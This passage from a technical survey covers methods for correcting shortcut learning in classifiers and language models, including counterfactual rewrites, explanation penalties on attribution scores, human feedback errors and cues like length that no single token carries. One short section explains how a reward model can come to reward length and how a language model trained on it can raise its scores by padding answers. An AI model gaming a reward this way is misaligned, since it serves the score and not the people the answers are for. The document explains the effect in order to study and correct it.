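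Cho and colleagues conclude that masking made the model more cautious and better calibrated, but somewhat worse at telling the two groups apart. They also report that the discharge words received much less attribution afterwards, but give no numbers. They did not remove the words from the test notes to measure the model's reliance on them directly.

They acknowledge that they did not compare their results with those from masking random words, and that the placeholder could itself become a signal. The second limitation could explain much of the result. If most of the masked words came from notes about next-day discharges, the placeholder would have become a sign of discharge during training. The test notes did not contain the placeholder, so the model would have predicted discharge less often even if it had learned no better reasons. Masking the test notes in the same way would help check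 this.

The words may also have been relevant. A surgeon's note that a patient should go home tomorrow is good evidence that is available when the model makes its prediction. Relying on it is a shortcut only if the aim is to predict discharge from the patient's condition rather than from the staff's plans. Cho and colleagues say their method does not fully separate these cases.

### What a word list misses

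In one example, the procedure masks "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" but leaves "home", so a reader could still guess the plan. A note that the patient's daughter will collect her after breakfast would convey the same information without using any word on the list.

Suppose the website in the review example also adds "verified buyer" to 90 percent of its reviews, and no other site uses the phrase. If someone deletes the tag, a rule based on this phrase will still be right on 90.5 percent of the training data, compared with 80 percent for the rule based on "excellent". CAIPI's copies don't fix this either, because a review with its tag switched keeps the phrase and the label.

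Repeating the loop can help with this. Once the tag stops being useful, the phrase should get higher attribution scores, and a person can mark it in the next round. This works less well if the information is spread over dozens of paraphrases, each too rare to stand out. A practical check is to write paraphrases that are not on the list, insert them into test inputs and measure how much the output changes.

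### Rewriting the relevant part

CAIPI varies the cue and keeps the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. This method is called counterfactual data augmentation. Workers replaced descriptions, hinted at sarcasm or changed the star rating.

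Rewriting a tagged positive review this way would turn it into a tagged negative one. If people rewrote all 1,000 reviews, the tag would appear equally often with each label, as it does when the system switches every tag. The advantage is that nobody would need to know that the tag was a problem, and the same would be true of "verified buyer" and any other cue the editors left alone.

| Training data | Linear classifier: original reviews | Linear classifier: rewritten reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: rewritten reviews |
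|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The rewrites helped far more than the same number of additional original reviews, at least on rewritten test reviews. Some of that gain may come from learning the editors' style, since a version of BERT could distinguish originals from rewrites 77 percent of the time. Results on text from other sources are more informative. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 85.1 percent after training with rewrites and 80.0 percent after training on 3,400 originals.

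Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained classifiers on what was left. Three of the five kinds of classifier still scored 58 to 60 percent on the original test reviews, so the parts people considered irrelevant helped predict the label. BERT scored 49 percent, about the same as guessing.

Workers took about five minutes to rewrite each review, so 1,000 reviews would take about 83 hours. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision, and the whole study, which also covered natural language inference, cost $10,778.

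The rewrites can also be incomplete. When two people edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26 percent on average. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses the case where an input has several relevant features and the editor changes only some of them. If editors always change "excellent" to "terrible" but leave "I've already bought a second one", that sentence will appear with both labels, and the classifier will learn to ignore a good sign of satisfaction.

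Language models can do some of this work. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated rewrites that changed more of the text than a minimal edit would. In some settings, these improved sentiment classifiers more than human-written rewrites did. But larger edits may also change the cue, which would weaken the contrast the method depends on.

### "Ignore this" and "attend to this"

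People can mark what a model should ignore or what it should attend to. Marking the tag takes one action per review, while marking every sign of satisfaction takes much longer, and the system may treat a missed phrase as irrelevant. But marking all the relevant parts would also exclude cues that nobody had noticed. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, note that an interactive loop reduces the work because people only need to correct faults the model shows. They also note that CAIPI needs extra storage for its copies. With three marked words and five copies for each, every corrected input adds 15 examples.

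Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared "attend to this" and "ignore this" feedback on pictures of clothing with added squares. They applied the feedback through a penalty during training and measured how well the networks' heat maps matched the clothing on a scale from 0 to 1. On one version of the dataset, the match was 0.27 without feedback, 0.44 with "attend to this" and 0.65 with "ignore this". On the other version, the figures were 0.21, 0.44 and 0.70.

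The researchers concluded that "ignore this" feedback is more valuable, although classification accuracy differed by only 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points between the two kinds, and both scored lower than no feedback. Without feedback, the networks classified about 88 percent of the test pictures correctly, far more than the 48 percent in Teso and Kersting's test, so either they hardly relied on the squares or the squares still helped on the test pictures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which kind of feedback is better at removing a shortcut, and it also used perfect marks.

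### Errors in people's feedback

Marks from real users are incomplete and imprecise. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, people tend to correct the few features that surprise them most and ignore the others. People are also poor at setting exact weights, which is a good reason to ask only whether a part is relevant. Wrongly marking "excellent" as irrelevant would produce copies that train the classifier to ignore praise. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight in training when the feedback may be unreliable. Corrections that each fix one prediction can also make a classifier worse overall, so it makes sense to check every update on separate data.

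The order in which people see good and bad explanations might also influence them. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 359 people each saw 40 heavily blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. In fact, the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, 60 percent of them correctly. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move each box. One group saw most of the wrong boxes in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly.

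In every group, people's final boxes covered about three quarters of the face on average. The order in which people saw errors had its clearest effect on how they corrected wrong boxes on difficult images. Among people who had seen most of the errors early, the final boxes overlapped the wrong ones by 19 percent, compared with 24 percent in the other two groups. Perfect corrections would still have overlapped by about 12.5 percent, because half of the wrong boxes were partly on the face.

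In the other experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. Between the sessions, the researchers told them that their feedback was updating the model. The second session was the same for everyone. People's boxes in that session covered 78 percent of the face on average, whether the boxes displayed in the first session had been mostly right or mostly wrong. When the displayed box was wrong, the group averages ranged only from 68 to 70 percent.

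Order effects of five percentage points or less seem minor compared with ordinary mistakes. On difficult images in the experiment with 359 people, the final boxes missed 38 percent of the face on average. People misperceived these images under time pressure, though every image had a clear right answer. Deciding whether the word "bug" is relevant to a software report requires a different kind of judgement, which the experiments did not test.

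### From classifiers to generated text

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, which covers work up to 2021, most used simple models based on word counts. Two used BERT or a similar model, and none used a generative language model. Kaushik and colleagues tested nothing larger than BERT, and the clinical study of 2026 also used a BERT-type classifier. The feedback experiments by Schramowski, Hagos, Pesenti and their colleagues used images. Howard and colleagues used a generative model, but to write training data for a classifier.

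CAIPI's copying step does not require a classifier. One could fine-tune a generative model on copies of a prompt that vary the cue but keep the same desired response. This is straightforward when the response is a verdict such as "positive", but harder when it is a summary that should name the website, because changing the tag would change the correct response. The explanation step is also harder to apply to a generative model. A long response has many sets of attribution scores, and someone would have to decide which to show before a person could correct them.

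## Penalising reliance on marked regions during training

CAIPI gets a classifier to ignore the site tag by adding edited reviews to its training data. Another approach leaves the data unchanged and adds a term to the loss, called an explanation penalty. The penalty grows when the parts of the input that people have marked get high attribution scores, so training lowers those scores while fitting the labels.

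### The loss, term by term

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this loss for a classifier:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{label loss}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{explanation penalty}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

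The first term is the usual loss on the labels, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class of example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked component $d$ of the input as irrelevant and 0 if not. This term sums the log-probabilities of all the classes, takes the gradient of the sum with respect to the input, and squares the gradient at the marked components. The third term, weight decay, discourages large parameters $\theta_i$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms.

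An example without marks adds nothing to the penalty, so people need to mark only some of the data. If they marked every part of every input, the penalty would make the model less sensitive to all of its input.

Ross and colleagues chose to penalise gradients on irrelevant parts of the input rather than reward large gradients on relevant ones. Zero is an obvious target for an irrelevant part, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant part should be, and a confident model often has small gradients even on features it should use. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked parts because marks can be imprecise. With a penalty, the model can still use a wrongly marked feature if it predicts the labels strongly enough.

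In a language model, a mark covers a whole token, so the penalty applies to every number in the token's embedding. If $M$ is the set of marked tokens and $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the second term for one text becomes

$$\lambda_1\sum_{t\in M}\Big\|\nabla_{e_t}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big\|^2 .$$

Ross and colleagues' text classifier had one input number for each word in its vocabulary, so someone could mark the tag as irrelevant even in reviews that don't contain it. But a sequence of tokens has no embedding for a missing tag, so the penalty doesn't directly change how the tag's absence affects the model's output.

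### A model with two words

Suppose a model predicts whether a review is positive from two inputs, a tag and the word "excellent", each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The tag has a weight of 3, the word has a weight of 1, and the bias is −2. For a review with both, the log-odds are $3+1-2=2$, so the probability of "positive" is $p=0.881$.

For an input with weight $w$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $w(1-p)$ and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-wp$. Their sum is

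$$w(1-2p).$$

For the tag, this is $3\times(1-1.762)\approx-2.28$, and its square, about 5.2, is the tag's penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_1$. The same calculation gives 0.58 for the word, but the word is unmarked, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

Setting the tag's weight to 0 would remove the penalty, but so would making the model less confident. If the bias falls to −4, then $p=0.5$ and $w(1-2p)$ is 0 for any weight. The tag still has a weight of 3, so deleting it would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.05.

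The label loss discourages the model from avoiding the penalty by always giving a probability of 0.5. On the 1,000 reviews from the earlier example, a model that uses only the word has a lower label loss than one that always gives 0.5. The penalty for the tag is zero for both, so the model that uses the word also has a lower total loss. This advantage would be smaller if the relevant feature were noisier or harder to learn.

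Ross and colleagues found that a very large $\lambda_1$ left the model no better than random guessing. Choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data does not work if those data contain the same misleading cue, because the penalty will seem only to reduce accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the label loss are about the same size, and report that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. They set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 in most of their experiments.

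### Grey squares and competing rules

The best-known test of this loss is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. As in Teso and Kersting's clothing pictures, each image has a grey square in a corner whose shade reveals the correct answer only in training. Ross and colleagues' network scored 96 percent on ordinary test digits. With the squares, it scored 99.6 percent in training and 55 percent on the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

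They measured how many marked examples were needed on a simpler dataset, the small colour grids that Teso and Kersting later used. Two rules each predict every label: whether the four corners have the same colour, and whether the three middle squares of the top row all have different colours. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. The network switched to the top-row rule when the corners were marked as irrelevant in about 1,000 examples, or 5 percent of the data. When every training batch included some marked examples, 50 were enough. With intermediate numbers of marked examples, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

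Marking regions can also reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But marking only the corners lowered accuracy on small datasets, perhaps because the rule that doesn't use the corners is harder to learn.

The same loss can search for alternative rules when nobody has marked anything:

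1. Train a model with no marks.
2. For each training example, find the inputs whose gradients are at least two thirds as large as the largest one, and mark them as irrelevant.
3. Train a new model with these marks.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the marks, and repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop moving to new places.

An expert can then choose the model with the best reasons. On the colour grids, the first two models used the two rules and the third did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although the last models relied on the squares again in some cases. On newsgroup posts, the important words changed from one model to the next, and test accuracy was unstable. If an auditor doesn't suspect the site tag, the method could still produce a second model that doesn't use it, and comparing the two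 models might reveal the cue.

### Penalising other scores

The gradient describes only small changes around the real input, so later methods penalise other attribution scores. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used Integrated Gradients. They add up the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get the token's score $a_i$, and add

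$$\lambda\sum_i(a_i-t_i)^2$$

to the loss, where $t_i$ is a target that people choose.

Their convolutional network classified toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave "I am gay" a 91.5 percent probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5 percent. Setting the target to 0 for a list of identity terms brought both probabilities to about 14 percent. On artificial sentences that used the same wording for every identity, the chance that the model scored a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.885 to 0.952.

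Replacing every identity term with one placeholder raised this chance to 0.930, but lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.73 to 0.61 on the original comments. The penalty raised that score from 0.73 to 0.75. Liu and Avci also set a target of 1 for words known to be toxic, which helped when they had little training data. Ross and colleagues had avoided such targets for gradients, but the scale of Integrated Gradients scores is known in advance because they add up to a change in probability.

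The main drawback of the penalty was slower training. It increased Liu and Avci's training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes when they used 50 points on the path for Integrated Gradients, and to 6 minutes when they used 10.

The targets can also come from a model instead of a person. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a common approach for small language models, in which researchers train a first model, calculate its attribution scores and use them as targets for further training. The paper warns that the targets inherit the first model's biases. If the first model relied on the tag, the second would be trained to rely on it too.

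Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised the effect of masking a word. They wanted BERT to stop treating words such as "muslim" and "black" as signs of hate speech in themselves. Yet these words are not simply irrelevant, since an insult may be hate speech only because of the group it is aimed at. They therefore calculated each word's score as

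$$\phi(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\big],$$

where $s$ is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and $x\setminus w$ is the text with the word masked. The average is over versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the words near $w$. The score thus represents what the word contributes whatever its neighbours are. Penalising its square leaves the model free to use the word in combination with others.

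The training data were about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. The second test used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained one of 25 identity terms, and any article classified as "hate" counted as an error. The figures are averages over ten training runs. The strength of the penalty is $\alpha$.

| Training of BERT | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
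|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty on masking, original neighbours kept | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| Penalty on masking, neighbours rewritten, $\alpha=0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty on masking, neighbours rewritten, $\alpha=1$ | 66.7 | 90.1% |

With the strong penalty, the model made fewer than half as many errors on the news articles and did about as well as before on Gab. Deleting the terms worked equally well on the news but gave a lower F1 on Gab, though this difference is uncertain because F1 varied by about 3 points between runs. A model could improve on the news articles just by calling fewer texts hateful. That probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the model with the strong penalty still found 69 percent of the hateful Gab posts, compared with 67 percent before.

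Returning to the model with two words shows how these penalties differ. The table gives the tag's penalty before multiplying by its constant.

| What the penalty squares | Original model | Bias lowered to −4 | Tag's weight set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the summed log-probabilities | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients of the probability | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Change in log-odds when the tag is masked | 9 | 9 | 0 |

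Kennedy and colleagues' score is a difference in log-odds, so changing the model's bias term doesn't reduce the penalty. Shrinking all the weights together still could.

### Penalising groups of inputs

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised scores from contextual decomposition. This method splits each layer's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and the part that comes from everything else. At the end of the network, the two parts add up to the logits, and the first part is the group's score. Calculating the score needs only a forward pass, whereas a penalty on gradients requires taking the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed for training, according to Rieger and colleagues.

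Scores for groups can also separate cues that occupy the same place. In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted for testing. Every pixel carried both the colour and part of the shape, so no region contained only the cue. Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels, which show colour but not shape, and did not penalise the scores of groups. Accuracy rose from 0.2 percent to 31 percent. The gradient penalty left it at 0.2 percent. A third method, based on a variant of Integrated Gradients, reached 10 percent, the same as guessing, because it made the network give the same answer every time. This is an extreme form of the loss of confidence in the two-word example.

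They also planted cues in short film reviews and trained an LSTM. When one made-up signal word marked each class, the penalty raised accuracy on clean test reviews from 57 to 75 percent. When "the" appeared only in one class and "a" only in the other, that accuracy rose from 58 to 68 percent. When "he" and "she" marked the classes, accuracy on reviews with these pronouns rose from 64 to 78 percent.

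But contextual decomposition needs a separate rule for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) argues that this may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which include most language models.

### Six methods on the same pictures

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods on Decoy MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothing. Four methods penalise reliance on marked regions, using gradients, Grad-CAM (a heat map from a late layer of an image network), influence functions or contextual decomposition. The fifth, HINT, rewards the network for attending to relevant regions, and the sixth is CAIPI's copying method. Without correction, the networks scored 79 percent on the digits and 58 percent on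 the clothing. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, when the marks were correct and when they were arbitrary.

| Method | Digits, correct marks | Digits, arbitrary marks | Clothing, correct marks | Clothing, arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | +20.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | −37.3 |
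| Contextual decomposition penalty | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| CAIPI's copies | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |

As hoped, the gradient penalty and CAIPI's copies removed nearly all the damage when the marks were correct and had little effect when they were arbitrary. Contextual decomposition gained almost as much on the digits from arbitrary marks as from correct ones, so most of its benefit there did not come from marking the square correctly. This casts some doubt on Rieger and colleagues' results too, since a penalty that helps regardless of the marks could also have helped with the planted words.

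The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked pictures, far fewer than the copies did. It also worked better when the marks covered only part of the square. On the clothing pictures, partial marks reduced the gain from the penalty from 31 points to 24. They reduced the gain from the copies from 29 points to 3, because the copies still contained the rest of the square.

Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data before turning the corrections on. The networks recovered with every method except contextual decomposition and influence functions. This matters because people usually discover a shortcut after a model has been trained.

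### Tests on language models

A penalty that works should help most on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. *ER-Test* (2022) points out that most studies of explanation penalties tested on data from the same source as the training data. It proposes three further kinds of test: datasets from other sources, contrast sets (inputs with small edits that change the right answer) and functional tests (which check an ability such as understanding negation).

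Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, used datasets from other sources. Their software shows the words that most influenced a classifier, lets a person click on words to raise or lower their importance, and retrains the classifier with importance targets of 1 or 0 for those words. They trained BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts, to classify short film reviews from SST, using existing human highlights instead of users' clicks.

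| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 93.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Penalty on squared differences | 94.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| Penalty on absolute differences | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

According to the abstract, improvements on data from other sources reach 18 percent, but the largest gain in these results is 12.5 percentage points, on the longer film reviews, which is still large. The simulated feedback came from highlights of relevant words, so the experiment doesn't show what people could achieve by marking only irrelevant ones.

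In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues lowered the importance of identity terms in a hate speech classifier, with mixed results. On posts from Gab, accuracy was 64.5 percent without the penalty. A penalty on squared differences lowered it to 62.3 percent when applied only to examples the model had classified correctly, and raised it to 67.9 percent when applied only to examples the model had got wrong. On another dataset, HatEval, the order was reversed, with 90.1 percent when the penalty covered correctly classified examples and 86.3 percent when it covered misclassified ones. Someone with only the original data could not tell which examples to penalise.

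Two graduate students needed about 60 seconds to correct an explanation using the software, compared with about 110 seconds to mark the relevant words in a text from scratch.

The models in these tests were all classifiers. The loss from Ross and colleagues sums over classes. For a generative model, this would become a sum over every token in the vocabulary, and almost all of those tokens are irrelevant to the answer, so the loss would need a small change. For a verdict, the sum could include just "positive" and "negative". For a long response, someone would again have to choose which tokens to include.

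### Lower scores with the same reliance

An explanation penalty trains the model to change its explanation scores, which may change more than its reliance does. Training could flatten the output around the inputs with and without the tag but leave a steep rise between them, so that the gradient is 0 at both inputs while the tag still determines the verdict. This is easier with text because real inputs use only the embeddings of real tokens, and training never tests the model at points between them. Redundant cues, like the tag and the footer in the earlier example, can also let the model satisfy the penalty without losing its reliance.

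Friedrich and colleagues found signs of a gap between scores and reliance. They measured how much of each attribution map fell on the square. On the digits, the gradient penalty reduced this share from 23 to 0 percent when measured with gradients, the score used in training. When measured with LIME, the share fell only from 60 to 32 percent.

Yet the same networks scored 98.8 percent on test digits with random squares, the same as networks trained without squares, so whatever LIME was detecting barely reduced accuracy. In these experiments, the penalty did reduce reliance on the square, and the disagreement comes more from the scores than from any remaining reliance. But the networks were small and the cue was a single square. A large language model might satisfy the penalty while still relying on the tag, even though these networks did not do the equivalent. Switching the tag in new reviews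 would reveal this. A low score for the tag would not rule it out, because the penalty was designed to produce a low score.

### Wrong reasons and right ones

A model that stops using one spurious cue may turn to another, as with CAIPI's copies. Friedrich and colleagues saw this on photographs of skin lesions, some of which contained coloured patches. After they penalised attention to the patches, heat maps showed the network attending to the dark corners of some photographs. The researchers treat this partly as a success because it revealed a cue they hadn't known about. However, none of the six methods improved accuracy on this dataset.

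In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) object more broadly that penalising wrong reasons doesn't teach a model the right ones, and that it is easier to point out the right reason than to list every possible mistake. They also argue that the gradients of the label loss and the penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so that training makes little progress.

Their alternative alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. In the second, the network also processes a copy of the picture that shows only the relevant region, and a small added layer learns to make the network's internal features for the full picture resemble those for the copy. They tested this on simple drawings and on photographs of two similar birds. In one test, networks learned to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, and then had to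 tell plain triangles from circles. With 100 training pictures, they scored 62 percent with labels only, 61 percent with a gradient penalty and 81 percent with the new method.

These results support the claim that showing a network the right region helps when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence against using penalties to correct a known shortcut, because the training pictures in this test contained no planted cue. In another experiment, Tao and Shokri planted coloured or grey squares, and their method again did best. But they also cite Friedrich and colleagues as evidence that penalties often fail to beat ordinary training. That is true for the skin photographs, but on the clothing images all four penalties beat ordinary training by at least 18 points, while HINT, which rewards reliance on the right regions, gained nothing.

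Tao and Shokri suggest removing known spurious features from the data instead of penalising them. This is sensible for a site tag but less suitable for identity terms, because the results of Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes needs the meaning of those terms. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of marks. Tao and Shokri planned to apply the two-step method to large language models in future work, with important words in the prompt as the relevant region.

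### Marks chosen at random

Adding a term to a loss often improves a model by making it harder to overfit, an effect called regularisation. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the marks. Other researchers had improved models that answer questions about pictures by training them to look where people look. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found that random regions produced similar improvements, and concluded that the training had worked by preventing overfitting to patterns in the language. A simpler form of regularisation that used no human marks did nearly as well as the best methods on their benchmark.

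Friedrich and colleagues' comparison uses arbitrary marks as the same kind of control, and shows that how much of the gain comes from regularisation depends on the method. With the gradient penalty, arbitrary marks produced 3.3 of the 19.9 points gained on the digits and 1.4 of the 31.1 gained on the clothing. The location of the square accounted for nearly all the rest. Lee and colleagues' results on sentiment include no such control, so regularisation could explain part of their 12.5-point gain.

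Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, ran a related test on a generative model, although their explanations were written text and not marks on the input. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness, using ratings and explanations from other language models. On expert-rated conversations, the average squared error for naturalness was 0.0175 after training on ratings alone and 0.0117 after training on ratings and explanations.

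They then replaced the explanations with random words. Words from the original explanations still helped, but less than the real explanations. Words from a dictionary helped little, and on several datasets they did no better than ratings alone. Shah and colleagues see this as a sign of regularisation. But words such as "robotic" or "repetitive" still indicate what naturalness means even in random order, and some versions used only words from explanations with the same rating. The dictionary words are the better control, and their small effect suggests that most of the benefit came from the explanations' content.

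The matching control for the site tag would be to train one model with the tag marked and another with an equally common, harmless word marked in the same reviews. If switching the tag changed the two models' verdicts equally often, marking the tag would have been no more effective than marking the harmless word.

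## Cues that no single token carries

Region feedback works only if a person can mark where the cue is. This is possible for a site tag, but other cues are properties of a whole text, such as its length, tone or dialect, or the gender its wording implies. To mark one of these, a person would have to mark almost every word, including the words that should decide the answer. Even when a cue starts in one place, the model's layers copy it to others, so a correction made inside the model may miss much of it.

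### Why length has no location

A familiar example comes from reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other language models towards answers that people like. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one somebody preferred. If the scores are $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the model's probability that answer A wins is usually

$$\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

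People often choose the longer answer, sometimes because it contains more of what they asked for. A reward model trained on these choices can lower its loss by rewarding length itself, and a language model trained on the reward model's scores can raise them by padding its answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra word raises the score by 0.004, whatever the word is. A 300-word answer then scores 0.8 more than a 100-word answer of the same quality, which gives it a 69 percent chance of winning. But the length effect of deleting any one word is only 0.004. If one word introduces a factual error that lowers the score by 0.5, and a friendly opening word adds 0.1, those two will top the list of attribution scores. Below them are roughly 300 scores of about 0.004 each, which add up to 1.2. Length has the largest total effect on the score, but it is easy to miss because it is split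 among the lowest entries.

Marking all 300 words as irrelevant wouldn't help, because an explanation penalty would then push the model to ignore the whole answer.

Implied gender is an intermediate case. Pronouns and first names carry much of it, and a person could mark those. But a biography without them may still mention a women's college or a fraternity, and many weaker hints in word choice may together allow a good guess.

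### Information moves between positions

Attention creates a different problem. At position $t$, an attention head adds to the hidden state

$$\Delta_h(t)=W_h\sum_{j\le t}a_h(t,j)\,V_h(j),$$

where $a_h(t,j)$ is the weight that the head gives to position $j$, $V_h(j)$ is a vector computed from the hidden state there, and $W_h$ is a matrix. If a review starts with a site tag, and every later position gives the tag some weight, then traces of the tag are in all the later hidden states after a single layer. Deleting the tag's own hidden state at that point leaves the copies in place.

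Gradients with respect to the input embeddings avoid this, because they follow every route back to the tag. The trouble starts when someone scores, masks or penalises hidden states as if each still belonged to the token at its position. (Vectors in latent reasoning never had a token of their own to begin with.)

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes had to recognise how two named things in a sentence are related, for example that one is the child of the other or that a bridge crosses a river. They read what the attention heads added just before the model wrote the second name. With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, probes that used contributions from all positions were right 90 to 91 percent of the time, compared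 with about 65 percent for probes that used only contributions from the last token of the first name. Guessing would give 20 percent, so that token carried some of the information, but much of it came from other positions.

Since $\Delta_h(t)$ is a sum over positions, Popovič and Färber could also divide a probe's decision among the words of the prompt. They compared these word scores with how typical each word was of the relation the probe had chosen. For example, "bridge" is typical of sentences about crossing. A probe that relied only on vocabulary should give its highest scores to the most typical words, but the average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115. The two rankings agreed strongly in 5 to 8 percent of the probe's errors.

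They conclude that vocabulary contributes to the probe's decisions but is not their main basis. I would put less weight on the low correlation than on the drop from 90 to 65 percent, because the typical vocabulary came from only five examples of each relation and such short lists are noisy.

For the same reason, the result does not rule out that the probes relied a good deal on vocabulary. Nearly half of the positive scores fell on typical words, and the probes were more precise on relations whose examples used similar wording.

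The scores also describe the probe's decision rather than the language model's. A word's score covers everything that attention gathered at its position, which can include information from earlier words. A person who marked "river" as irrelevant might be marking what the model had stored there about the preceding verb.

### Rewriting a text along one property

The definition of reliance stays the same when a cue is spread across a text, but the edit has to change the whole text. To measure how much a reward model relies on length, one can have a language model write a long and a short version of each answer that make the same claims, then average the difference in score across answers.

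Rewriting a text to change one cue changes other things too. The language model may correct spelling or add its own style, which may raise the reward model's score. Suppose that long answers written by people score 2.0 on average and their shortened versions score 1.8. Length then seems to add 0.2. If the language model now expands the short versions to the original length and these score 2.5, the rewriting itself has probably added about 0.5, and length adds 0.7. The second comparison is fairer because the language model has rewritten both sets of answers. The expanded versions serve as a control, as a sham edit does for single tokens.

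This control fails if the longer versions gain useful examples or the shorter ones lose a necessary step, so somebody has to check that the long and short versions make the same claims. Sometimes they can't, because length is partly a relevant feature. For example, a question that asks for all the planets needs a longer answer than one that asks for the largest.

Length is simple to correct for. If 200 extra words raise a score by 0.7, one can subtract 0.0035 per word from every score. The estimate should come from the rewrites, because longer answers in ordinary data may also be better, and a slope fitted to that data would remove credit for quality. Tone and dialect have no such count, so they need another method.

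### Naming the cue in words

It is easier to say "long answers" than to mark one. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a system in which people correct a classifier with a short phrase. They designed it for images:

1. The person looks at pictures from one class, with those that the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other.
2. The person types a phrase for what the misclassified pictures have in common, such as "forest".
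3. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same vector space, measures how well each picture matches the phrase. A threshold splits the pictures into two groups.
4. The person sees the split, with a score for how well it separates errors from correct answers, and can try another phrase.
5. The system applies the split to the training pictures of that class and retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses:

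$$\max\big(L(D_{\text{match}}),\,L(D_{\text{no match}})\big).$$

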